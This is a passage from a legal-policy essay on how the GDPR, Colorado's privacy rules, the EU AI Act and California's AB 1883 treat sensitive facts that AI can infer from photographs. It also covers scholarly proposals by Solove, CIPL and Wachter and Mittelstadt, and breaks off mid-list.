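The two approaches give very different results for a photograph of 40 people in a shopping street. One woman wears a headscarf, an old man leans on a stick, and two men hold hands. A viewer can deduce something about a category listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, and a vision model could attempt it for all 40 people. On a broad reading of the Court's test, the picture is sensitive data from the moment somebody takes it. A tourist who took it would be exempt, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. But a company that sells stock photographs would need one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, and none covers ordinary commercial interests, so it would probably have to obtain explicit consent from all 40 people. Shops would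 have the same problem every day with footage from their security cameras.

The broad reading also makes a picture's legal status depend on the state of research. Until Poplin and colleagues published their results in 2017, doctors did not know that a photograph of the retina showed a patient's sex. If a classifier for religion or politics improved, a company's archive of staff portraits could become sensitive data without the company doing anything. The company would also need to know how accurate the classifier was. Kosinski and colleagues' laboratory predictions of political orientation were so weak that a judge could reasonably decide they reveal nothing about any one person.

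If sensitivity depends instead on the purpose of the processing, the street photograph is ordinary data until somebody analyses it for a sensitive fact, so the stock photo company can keep and sell it under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Article 9 would apply to a customer who later ran a religion classifier on it, but by then the picture may have passed through several companies, and the woman in the headscarf would have no way of knowing it had been analysed. The ordinary rules offer some help because they forbid using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but they don't require the seller to treat the picture as sensitive from the start, when protecting her would have been easiest.

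Under both approaches, a company that analyses a photograph and stores the label "Muslim" next to a face holds sensitive data, whether or not the label is true. The approaches disagree about whether the photograph itself is sensitive data before anyone has analysed it. On that question, courts could still distinguish photographs from the cases decided so far. Any reader could infer a man's sexual orientation directly from his husband's name, and the Lithuanian commission was publishing the name online, where anyone could read it. Nobody analyses most street photographs, and inferring a stranger's politics from one takes a trained model that is often wrong.

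The Court's language makes such a distinction difficult, however. Privacy-Web's *Zaak OT een streep door de contextuele benadering van bijzondere persoonsgegevens*, a Dutch commentary on the Lithuanian case, concludes in its title that the ruling has ended the contextual approach to sensitive data. In practice, data protection authorities do not treat every street camera as a breach of Article 9, but this leaves camera operators relying on a reading of the law that the Court has not endorsed.

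### The draft that said "directly"

A European Commission draft of the Digital Omnibus, leaked in November 2025, would have limited Article 9's protection to data that "directly reveal" a listed fact. This wording was clearly a response to the Court's rulings. A spouse's name reveals sexual orientation only by deduction, so it would probably have lost its protection, as would most of the website visits in the Meta case.

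The Commission's official proposal, published on 19 November, left the definition of special categories unchanged but kept a new exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems unintentionally. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed the exception in principle but listed it among the provisions that needed refinement.

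The proposal then went to the Council of the European Union (not the Council of Europe), where national governments negotiate EU laws. An early compromise text dropped several of the Commission's other proposed changes to the GDPR, including a new definition of personal data. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Governments were due to agree on a position in June 2026, but eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, as the Czech technology association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

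They reached an agreement on 21 October, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although the privacy organisation noyb wrote that the text had Germany's support. Germany's reported objections concerned the protection of trade secrets, the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, and had little to do with sensitive data.

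The Council's position is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the Commission. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported for netzpolitik.org that the political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Until the institutions agree, the Court's interpretation of Article 9 continues to apply.

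### Sensitive data as a residue

The main change the Council wants to Article 9 is an eleventh exception, for AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its terms in the October agreement. Sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue, so a company may not collect them on purpose. If it finds any, it must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the system's outputs and prevent them from reaching third parties.

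A Council draft from May, published as *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would add the exception as a new point (k) in Article 9(2), set its conditions in a new Article 9(5), and leave the ban in Article 9(1) unchanged. A company would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, check regularly that they work, and document the results throughout the system's life. It could keep sensitive data if erasing them was impossible or required "manifestly disproportionate effort", for instance because it would have to re-engineer the model.

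The draft also contained a separate exception for biometric data used to confirm someone's identity, if that person alone controls the data or the means of checking them. A phone that unlocks with its owner's face could meet this condition.

The AI exception would be valuable to a company that trains a general vision model on billions of pictures from the internet. Many of the pictures show headscarves, wheelchairs or political placards, and the company does not need to know whose they are. A company that wanted to build a depression detector could not rely on the exception, because the draft excludes cases in which the purpose requires sensitive data. That company would need an existing exception, such as explicit consent.

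The new exception in the May draft also excludes sensitive data that a company collects through prompts while a system is in use. If a manager uploads a colleague's photograph and asks a vision-language model whether she looks ill, the photograph is presumably part of the prompt, so the provider could not use the exception to justify processing it. The exception therefore helps companies build models that can infer sensitive facts, but gives them little help with using those models to do so.

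The duty to delete sensitive data is hard to carry out under the Court's broad test, because a company has to find sensitive pictures before it can erase them. If a picture is sensitive whenever somebody could deduce a person's religion from it, the company would have to run every picture it holds through a model that infers religion. It would be making the inferences that Article 9 is meant to restrict, and might then have to delete most of its pictures of people. In practice, the company would probably keep the pictures and argue that the effort was disproportionate, which becomes easier to argue as the boundary of sensitive data becomes less certain.

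Latvia objected to the exception for a different reason. In comments that the Council of the EU circulated, its government argued that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality and could fragment the law. For example, the exception would not cover a historian who kept the same pictures in a filing system.

Noyb criticizes another part of the agreement, a new Article 88bis that would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest" instead of consent. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. But according to Cornelißen, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. A legitimate interest alone does not permit the use of sensitive data, which also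 requires an exception under Article 9. How many photographs Article 88bis would make available for AI therefore depends partly on how many count as sensitive.

### Should the law cover only direct disclosure?

Supporters of a narrower rule want companies to be able to tell in advance which data it covers. Under the Court's test, coverage depends on what somebody else might deduce, perhaps with software that doesn't exist yet. An organisation that can't tell whether its data is covered has to either ask everybody for explicit consent or ignore the problem. Most will ignore it, so the rule will give little protection to the people who need it most. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes the broader complaint that authorities' interpretations have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". Industry associations argue more generally, in BSA's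 *Joint Industry Statement*, that complicated and overlapping digital rules create unnecessary costs and hamper innovation.

AI developers cannot in practice obtain explicit consent from everyone in a billion photographs. If a company instead removed every picture from which someone might deduce a disability or a religion, its model would recognise wheelchairs and headscarves poorly, and would work less well for the people who use or wear them.

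But the Council's exception addresses much of this second argument without changing the definition. Lawmakers can allow for sensitive facts that unavoidably end up in training data and still restrict anyone who sets out to infer them. The leaked draft would have gone much further by applying to every organisation, including those that don't train AI.

The argument against limiting the rule to direct disclosure is that companies increasingly learn sensitive facts by inference. Such a rule would have covered nearly everything that mattered in the computer files of 1981, but an insurer today could omit the question about illness from its form and infer the answer from a customer's photographs. The rule would give the insurer a reason to do this, and the customer would lose the chance to refuse to answer.

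Even the narrower rule would probably cover an insurer that wrote "coeliac disease" in her file, because that label reveals the illness directly. But the insurer could instead put her in "segment 4417", a group of customers whose pictures have similar features, and charge the whole segment more. If most people in the segment have the disease, the insurer has acted on her illness without naming it. The Court's test lets a judge consider what membership of the segment reveals, but under the leaked wording the insurer could argue that a segment number does not directly reveal anything.

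The word "directly" would also have provided less certainty than its supporters hoped. A photograph of a woman in a headscarf directly shows the scarf but only suggests her religion, since some women wear one after chemotherapy. A pharmacy order names a medicine but not the patient's illness. Courts would have had to decide how many steps of reasoning were too many, much as they now have to decide how probable an inference must be.

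## Laws that regulate the inference: Colorado, the EU AI Act and California

Under the CJEU's rulings on the GDPR, a photograph's legal status depends on what somebody could deduce from it. Colorado, the EU and California also have rules that apply when an organisation actually makes a deduction, or uses software built to make it. Colorado usually requires consent. The EU's AI Act bans some inferences from people's faces, voices and bodies, and from January 2027 California will ban employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions.

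### Colorado asks for consent

The Colorado Privacy Act, in force since July 2023, covers organisations that handle large amounts of data about the state's residents. The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, wrote detailed rules under the Act and introduced the term "sensitive data inference". It means an inference that an organisation makes from personal data, alone or combined with other data, and uses to indicate one of these facts about a person:

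- racial or ethnic origin
- religious beliefs
- a mental or physical health condition or diagnosis
- sex life or sexual orientation
- citizenship or citizenship status

According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2022), the rules respond to a concern that companies can infer sensitive facts from other data, often without people knowing. Colorado's list of sensitive data includes citizenship, which the GDPR's doesn't, but omits political opinions and trade union membership. A company in Denver could therefore run Kosinski's political classifier on its customers' portraits without making a sensitive data inference under the rules.

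The Colorado Department of Law's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) illustrates the definition with web browsing data, which may not be sensitive in general but become so when used to infer someone's sexual orientation. Another example is location data that a company uses to infer that someone visited a mosque and, from that, their religion. By the same reasoning, the stock photo company's picture of a shopping street stays ordinary data until somebody uses it to infer a sensitive fact, however good classifiers become.

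The term "sensitive data inference" also covers cases that Colorado's definition of biometric data leaves out. That definition includes photographs, and the data generated from them, only if somebody uses them for identification. Software that sorts a shop's customers by ethnicity without identifying them therefore processes no biometric data, but the ethnicity it assigns to each customer is still a sensitive data inference.

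Companies generally need consent for these inferences. The Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data* allows them to go without it for people over 13 only if they meet four conditions:

- A reasonable consumer would find the purpose obvious from the context.
- The company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or of finishing the processing, whichever comes first.
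- It does not transfer, sell or share the inference with contractors that process data for it, affiliates or anyone else.
- It uses the data and the inference only for the purpose it has disclosed.

The company must also describe the inferences and the deletion schedule in its privacy notice, and explain in its data protection assessment how it deletes the inferences and verifies the deletion.

An online clothing shop might qualify for the exemption if it invited customers to upload a picture and then suggested trousers cut for wheelchair users. It would probably lose the exemption if it sent the pictures to another company's vision-language model, because that contractor would then have the inference too. The limit on sharing excludes many small companies, which rent such models instead of running their own.

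Deleting an inference doesn't reverse a decision already based on it. If an insurer inferred an illness from a customer's profile picture and raised the premium, deleting the inference later that day wouldn't lower the premium. The requirement of an obvious purpose does more to prevent this, since no reasonable customer would expect an insurer to use a profile picture to set premiums.

Consent works badly for people who never deal with the company. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out that a company can't notify somebody it can't identify or ask for their consent. If a customer uploads a wedding photograph and the company infers a guest's illness, the guest has had no chance to agree, and the company may not know whom to ask.

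### California lets people see the inference

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), covers many more inferences than Colorado's rules but gives people less control over them. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes or abilities, for example, so it covers moods and personality traits as well as the usual sensitive categories.

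In March 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that people who request their data from a company are entitled to its internal inferences about them, provided that the company drew the inferences from the kinds of information the California Consumer Privacy Act lists and used them to create a profile. This applies even if the original information came from public sources. The company doesn't have to reveal a trade secret such as its algorithm, but if it withholds the inference itself, it has to show that an exception applies.

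A Californian could therefore find out that a company had labelled her "neurotic" from her profile picture, a label that Colorado's rules would not normally cover. But she would find out only afterwards, and only if she asked. She may also have difficulty getting the label deleted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the CCPA's right to deletion as covering information that a business collected from the consumer, and the company generated this label itself.

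### Emotions at work and in education

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Article 5(1)(f) bans companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble justifies this ban mainly on the grounds that the technology is unreliable and lacks a sound scientific basis, and that employees and students are in a weak position to resist it.

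The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could disagree with them.

According to *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the guidelines would not let a supermarket use cameras to track the emotions of its shop-floor staff. But a broadcaster may count how often its news presenters smile at the camera, as long as it doesn't use the count to conclude that they are happy. The guidelines therefore allow software to detect facial movements but not to infer emotions from them.

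This is a sensible place to draw the line, because detecting a smile is far more reliable than inferring happiness from it. But a manager who receives a weekly count of each employee's smiles can make that inference without software. The guidelines treat this use of the information as emotion recognition, although the Act bans *AI systems* that infer emotions, and here a person would make the inference.

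Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so a lorry may carry a camera that warns a tired driver. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, warns that physical states and emotions can be hard to tell apart, because pain and fatigue produce expressions that software can mistake for emotions. The Act doesn't specify whether a mood counts as an emotion.

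The guidelines say that the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring of well-being, such as detecting stress or burnout. They also treat an "attitude" as equivalent to an emotion, so that companies can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The EU would probably prohibit four of the entries that Snap's patent proposed for an employee's record ("stress", "anger", "disrespect" and "negative attitude to work"), but it might allow "tiredness".

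The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include video meetings and recruitment, so an employer can't score the emotions of job applicants. The term does not cover customers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. Because employees are on the same calls, the employer has to make sure that the software analyses only the customers.

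The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data. According to the law firm Freshfields, this includes typing patterns, body posture and facial expressions, but not the content of written text. The ban therefore stops an employer from inferring anger from how hard somebody types, but not from what they write. This limit also matters for vision-language models, which can use the whole picture. The ban probably doesn't apply if a model infers from an untidy desk and three coffee cups that an employee working from home is unhappy, because the model hasn't used her face or body.

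Lawyers disagree about whether the ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers inferring intentions as well as emotions. The Act's general definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", but the article mentions only emotions. Freshfields reads the guidelines as extending the ban to intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees that they are covered, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unclear. The answer could determine whether the ban applies to an employer that uses video calls to predict which employees are about to resign.

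### Sorting people by their bodies

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Unlike the ban on emotion recognition, it isn't limited to work and education, and it has no exception for people who consent.

Anyone who sold the dating-site classifier in the EU to tell gay people from straight people would violate this ban. The dispute over whether the classifier relies on jaws or glasses would probably not help them, because the numbers that the network computes from a face are biometric data under the Act either way. The ban would not apply to a model that infers a person's religion from a calendar on the kitchen wall, because that model uses no physical characteristics. The GDPR would still treat the result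 as sensitive data.

Most of the categories in Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act come from the GDPR's list, but health is missing. The article therefore does not ban software that infers depression from a portrait, though whoever uses it still needs one of the GDPR's ten exceptions. The Act also uses "race" where the GDPR uses "racial or ethnic origin". A court would probably reject the argument that Uyghurs are an ethnic group and not a race, since accepting it would allow software that identifies Uyghurs, the clearest example of what the ban is meant to prevent.

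Two other exceptions are more important. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which lets developers check whether a face recognition system works equally well for different groups. It also doesn't cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Taken literally, this might allow a European police force to sort faces by ethnicity. The preamble's example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour suggests a much narrower exception, but the wording leaves room for argument in law enforcement, the setting where Chinese police used the technology.

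If racial information inside a diagnostic model like CheXzero led to more mistakes for Black patients, the ban would probably not help them, because nobody uses the model to categorise patients by race.

### Two meanings of "biometric"

The GDPR counts data about someone's body or behaviour as biometric only if they allow or confirm the person's unique identification, but the AI Act's definition has no such condition.

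If an EU railway repeated Network Rail's emotion trial without identifying passengers, it would be processing biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Without the AI Act's broader definition of biometric data, an employer could avoid the ban on emotion recognition by using software that couldn't tell employees apart.

The Commission's guidelines apply the AI Act's definition of biometric data under the AI Act and the GDPR's under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14 of the AI Act, its concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. If a court took this to mean that the data must allow identification, much emotion recognition would fall outside the ban. The Commission has the better argument, because lawmakers knew the GDPR's definition and left out its identification requirement, but a defendant could still cite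 the recital.

Data protection authorities had already acted against emotion recognition under the GDPR. In 2022, Hungary's authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop the analysis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify them as biometric data under Article 9. It also required a separate assessment for employees because of their subordinate position. Regulators can therefore use the GDPR's general principles to stop an inference that isn't on its list of special categories, but only after investigating the particular case.

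Both bans in the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's main enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, well above the GDPR's maximum.

The EU AI Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Until then, a shop or railway station that uses emotion recognition on its customers has to comply with the GDPR and tell people about the system, but it can use software that doesn't meet the high-risk standards.

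### How AB 1883 shrank

California already lets people see many of the inferences that companies make about them. In February 2026, Assemblymember Isaac Bryan introduced AB 1883, a bill to ban some of those inferences at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, which followed a broader one of his that had stalled the year before.

The March version would have banned employers from using any surveillance tool that incorporated one of four technologies, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026):

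- emotion recognition
- gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk
- face recognition, except to unlock a device or a secure area
- the collection of "neural data", meaning measurements of the brain or the rest of the nervous system

It would also have banned employers from using such tools to infer a worker's race, religion, disability, sexual orientation or other status protected by California's employment discrimination law. The ban would also have covered inferences about who was taking part in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. Bryan's examples included Perceptyx, which analyses staff surveys and other information and can reportedly create a "union vulnerability index".

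Business groups objected that a security camera that keeps recording during a strike might "identify" the strikers. This was the stronger of their two objections, because the text banned tools for identifying people as well as for drawing conclusions about them. The groups also feared that the bill would cover staff surveys in which employees volunteer their religion or veteran status. That objection is weak, because the employer infers nothing when an employee states her religion.

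CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), a legislative record kept by a Californian news organisation, shows what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 April | The bill bans inferences about emotions and from gait, instead of the technologies. The ban on face recognition stays. |
| 18 May | Employers may use face recognition, but not to make inferences for firing, deactivating or disciplining workers. |
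| 2 July | The bans on gait inferences, face recognition, protected status and protected activity all disappear. |
| 13 August | Independent contractors lose their protection, and workers lose the right to sue. |
| 21 August | The ban covers tools used to infer emotions, instead of all AI tools capable of it. |

The Assembly passed the broader bill by 52 votes to 12 in May and accepted the Senate's narrower version by 56 to 8 on 30 August. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 30 September. Some summaries still cover the older version. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), for example, reproduces the final law below a summary that still includes gait and religious beliefs.

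The last amendment matters most for vision-language models. A general model can guess an emotion from almost any picture of a face, so a ban on tools "capable of" doing so might have stopped employers from using them on any footage of their staff. The California Assembly's analysis of the May text, *AB 1883* (2026), had already warned that the ban might cover a security camera able to detect "unease". Under the final law, an employer may run a general model on the footage as long as it doesn't use the model to infer emotions. An investigator would need to see what the employer asked the model, and a question typed into a general model leaves less evidence than a product sold for emotion recognition.

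### What remains of the bill

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). It bans public and private employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. It also covers tools that analyse text, because its definition of a surveillance tool isn't limited to biometric data. In that respect it is broader than the EU's ban. But it protects only employees, so a company may still score the emotions of job applicants in video interviews.

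California, like the EU, distinguishes counting a behaviour from inferring a feeling. The trade publication HR Dive mentions Burger King's "Patty", an assistant in employees' headsets that can detect phrases associated with friendliness. In California, an employer could probably legally use software to record whether an employee said "welcome", but not to infer that she was feeling friendly.

One exemption covers the development of aircraft and of national security, military, space or defence products, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. The law is less clear about safety. It doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Barnes & Thornburg read this as allowing safety tools that don't infer emotions or collect neural data. However,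 earlier versions of the bill explicitly barred safety tools from making AI inferences about emotions, and the Senate removed that condition. An employer could therefore argue that the law now lets it infer anger to prevent violence. The Commission's guidelines limit the EU's safety exception to protecting life and health where there is an explicit need, and exclude the protection of property.

Employers can be fined up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. For a company that monitors 1,000 employees on 250 days a year, the maximum fine would be $500 if the whole programme counted as one violation, $500,000 if there were one violation per employee, and $125 million if there were one per employee per day. The March version set the penalty "per employee", which would have ruled out the lowest figure, but a later amendment removed those words.

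Since the August amendments, the state's Labor Commissioner may enforce the law but doesn't have to. Public prosecutors can also bring cases. The commissioner mainly enforces laws on wages and retaliation, and the Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that enforcing this one would cost $2.6 million in the first year.

### One webcam in three offices

Suppose an insurance company requires its claims staff in Denver, Dublin and Los Angeles to leave their webcams on. Every minute, software scores each employee's attention and stress and infers their probable ethnicity.

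Colorado's rules on sensitive data inferences don't apply to the company's Denver employees, because the Colorado Privacy Act protects people acting as individuals or members of a household, not as employees. The Act also exempts certain employment records, a term that the Colorado Department of Law's *CPA Version 2 Proposed Draft Regulations* (2022) set out to define. If the company used the same software on customers during video calls, it would need their consent to infer their ethnicity. It would need consent for the stress score only if it used the score to indicate a health condition. The attention score would normally be unrestricted.

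In Dublin, the EU AI Act bans the stress score as an inference about emotions and the ethnicity label as biometric categorisation, even if the employees consent. Whether the company may track attention depends on how the software measures it. Under the Commission's guidelines, schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' attention and interest, but they may use eye-tracking that only checks where a student is looking during an online exam. By analogy, the company could record that an employee looked away from the screen for four minutes, but could not use software to infer from her expression that she was bored.

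In Los Angeles, the stress score will probably be illegal from January 2027, although AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state" and the company might argue that stress is a physical state. The attention score will probably be legal, because the law's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a webcam picture. The company would break the law if it produced the same score with a headband that recorded brain activity.

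AB 1883 also allows the ethnicity label, which the version that passed the Assembly in May would have banned. California's discrimination law forbids the company to promote or dismiss people because of their ethnicity, but an employee would have to show that it had done so. The CCPA could help her because it gives her the right to see any inference about her, including those that AB 1883 allows. It has covered employees of larger companies since an exemption for them expired, so she could ask for all three scores and use the ethnicity label as evidence.

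### A new list in place of the old one

All three laws avoid a problem with the GDPR's list, because they don't require anyone to decide what an unanalysed photograph might reveal. But each law names the inferences it restricts, and no two of the lists are the same. The table's EU column covers only inferences from biometric data.

| Inference | Colorado's rules | EU AI Act, Article 5 | California's AB 1883 |
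|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Consent | Banned | Not covered |
| Religion | Consent | Banned | Not covered |
| Sexual orientation | Consent | Banned | Not covered |
| Health | Consent | Not covered | Not covered |
| Citizenship | Consent | Not covered | Not covered |
| Political opinions | Not covered | Banned | Not covered |
| Trade union membership | Not covered | Banned | Not covered |
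| Emotions | Only as a sign of a health condition | Banned at work and in education | Banned for employees |
| Personality | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Personality inference is the clearest gap in the AI Act's prohibitions. A recruiter who scores applicants' conscientiousness from their LinkedIn pictures infers neither an emotion nor any of the attributes in Article 5(1)(g). Evidence that such scores measure personality is no better than evidence that a scowl indicates anger, and applicants are in as weak a position as employees. The Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the rules that apply to it.

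A company can also change what its software reports, replacing "bored" with "looked away", "sad" with "tired", or an ethnicity with a numbered customer segment. The Commission anticipated some of this when it treated attitudes as emotions, but regulators will always be reacting to new labels. The history of AB 1883 also shows that the lists depend on politics as well as harm. Between March and July, the bill dropped religion and disability, although employers could still infer both just as easily.

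Supporters of these bans can reply that a ban on a named inference is much easier to enforce than a general standard. A regulator only has to show that an employer used AI to infer emotions, not that the inferences were wrong. Lawmakers could therefore ban the tools without settling the dispute among psychologists about how much a face reveals. An employer can't defend itself with a validation study, and the ban still applies when the software improves. This is an advantage because an accurate reading can also harm an employee.

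Colorado's definition also covers inaccurate inferences, such as one that a company uses to indicate an illness the person doesn't have.

Accuracy matters again when an employer relies on an exception. The Commission's guidelines limit the medical and safety exceptions to what is strictly necessary and proportionate. An employer that wants to detect panic among workers in a dangerous plant would have trouble meeting that standard if nine in ten of its alarms were false.

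## Proposals to repair or replace the categories

Colorado, the EU and California restrict certain inferences by name, so their lawmakers still have to maintain a list. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to depend less on such lists, but they disagree about what should replace them and how much AI can infer from ordinary data.

To test these proposals, suppose a supermarket films its aisles to deter theft, then starts running a vision-language model on the footage to guess which customers are pregnant. The model uses clues such as a loose coat, a hand resting on the stomach and the shelves where a woman stops. If it flags her, the till prints a voucher for nappies. Target inferred pregnancy from purchases, but this supermarket can do so before the customer has bought anything.

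Suppose 300 of the 10,000 women who visit in a week are pregnant. If the model flags 70% of them and 5% of the others, it will flag 210 women who are pregnant and 485 who aren't. Only about 30% of the vouchers will reach pregnant women, but the supermarket may accept that, since a wasted voucher costs it almost nothing.

### Solove: regulate harm and risk

The most sweeping criticism comes from Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, who calls the sensitive data approach "a dead end". His argument has four premises:

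- The categories are arbitrary. Lawmakers have no coherent theory of what belongs on the list, and many categories have blurry borders.
- With machine learning, most data outside the categories can support inferences about facts inside them.
- Many privacy laws also treat data as sensitive if they support such an inference.
- Lawmakers can't learn anything useful for regulation by looking only at the data.

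If the premises about inference are right, nearly all personal data can be sensitive, and most organisations are already processing vast amounts of it illegally. Solove concludes that the law should match its protections to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data, rather than to categories of data.

A legislature could keep the categories small by ignoring inferences, but a supermarket could then find out which customers were pregnant without collecting any listed data. Solove restated this dilemma in October 2026, writing that privacy laws are "in a bind" whether or not they recognise inferences. He cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred attributes including health, religion and social class.

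Legislators have kept extending their lists of sensitive data. Some American states have added neural data, but Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers this insufficient. California's new workplace law has a similar gap, since it stops employers from measuring attention with a brain-recording headband but not with a webcam.

Solove's conclusion that nearly everything is sensitive depends on how strong an inference has to be. A loose coat might raise the probability that a customer is pregnant from 3% to 4%. If that increase is enough, almost any picture of her is health data. If the law required the conclusion to be more likely than not, a single picture of the coat would not be health data, though a record of her visits over several months might be. The CJEU has not set such a threshold, so Solove's problem applies in Europe, but a court or legislature could reduce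 it by setting one, without abandoning categories.

His alternative requires somebody to judge harm, which is difficult in advance. A voucher for nappies may please a woman who has told everyone she is pregnant. It could also reveal a teenager's pregnancy to her parents, put a woman with a violent partner in danger, or distress someone who has just had a miscarriage. The supermarket doesn't know which customers are in these situations, and it would have to collect much more sensitive information to find out. The average harm from a voucher is probably small and the worst harm very serious, so a law based on risk has to specify which matters.

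An inference that can harm people can also be useful in research. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, Ohm (2021) reviews an article by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman and notes how hard it is to prevent harmful inferences while permitting science. For example, research on heart disease led to the discovery that retinal photographs reveal a patient's sex.

Solove's argument partly answers the objection that harm is hard to predict. If organisations can't tell what their data might reveal, a list doesn't let them know in advance which data it covers, which is supposed to be its advantage. Legislators can also judge some harms themselves, as the EU did when it banned emotion recognition at work. But a legislature that does this repeatedly will end up with a list of forbidden uses, so a law based on harm may still need lists to be enforceable.

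### Who assesses the risk?

Many companies would also like the law to consider risk. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, which funds it together with more than 85 member companies and other sponsors. CIPL's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Solove and recommends regulating sensitive uses instead of sensitive categories. Some types of data would count as "likely sensitive", but a company could rebut this presumption with a risk assessment and suitable safeguards.

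CIPL's best examples are uses of sensitive data that protect people. A self-driving car should be able to tell someone in a wheelchair from someone sitting on a bench, and its cameras will film people outside hospitals and places of worship who can't realistically give consent. A bank needs to know its customers' ethnicity to check whether its software unfairly refuses mortgages to one group, and hospitals need to know patients' race to check diagnostic software for similar bias.

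CIPL also points out that existing lists are inconsistent. Many American laws treat location as sensitive, while the GDPR doesn't. The GDPR's list includes philosophical beliefs, which are largely absent from American ones. CIPL adds that the GDPR's rule on biometric data already depends on purpose.

Who paid for these arguments doesn't determine whether they are right, but the funding matters because CIPL's approach would let companies judge first whether their own plans are risky. The supermarket could write that a voucher harms nobody, promise to delete the footage every night and declare the presumption rebutted. CIPL wants stronger controls where data are more sensitive or the impact on people is greater, and it asks regulators to publish templates and examples, but it doesn't propose that anyone outside the company approve the assessment before the software is used.

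The paper's legal support is also weaker than it appears. CIPL cites a ruling on Google's scanning of millions of books to show that courts weigh the benefits of technology to society. It attributes the ruling to the CJEU, but an American court made it, in a copyright case.

Lawmakers can accept Solove's premises without trusting companies in this way. A regulator could assess the risk, or the law could set a presumption, hard to rebut, that some uses are harmful. The supermarket's plan would probably fail a demanding assessment, because the benefit is a few extra nappy sales and some of the possible harms are severe.

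### A right to reasonable inferences

Another proposal would require companies to defend their inferences. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law concentrates on the data that go into a system and gives people little control over what the system infers from them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them than other data, even though inferences may now pose the greatest risks to privacy. They conclude that the law should focus on what organisations infer and decide, whatever type of data the organisations start from.

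A shopping trolley could recommend products based on what is already in it and how fast the customer is pushing it. The trolley could influence her choices without anyone knowing who she is, so a law that protects only data about identifiable people might not apply.

Wachter and Mittelstadt described European law before the CJEU's rulings on indirect disclosure, which gave sensitive inferences stronger protection, even when the inferences are wrong. But the Court has not required companies to show that their inferences are reasonable, so the main gap the two scholars identified remains.

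The proposed right would cover "high-risk inferences". An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify and someone uses it for an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that either condition should be enough, though they leave this open to debate. Sending a voucher is not an important decision, but guessing that a customer is pregnant invades her privacy, so the right would cover the supermarket's inference.

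Before using such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
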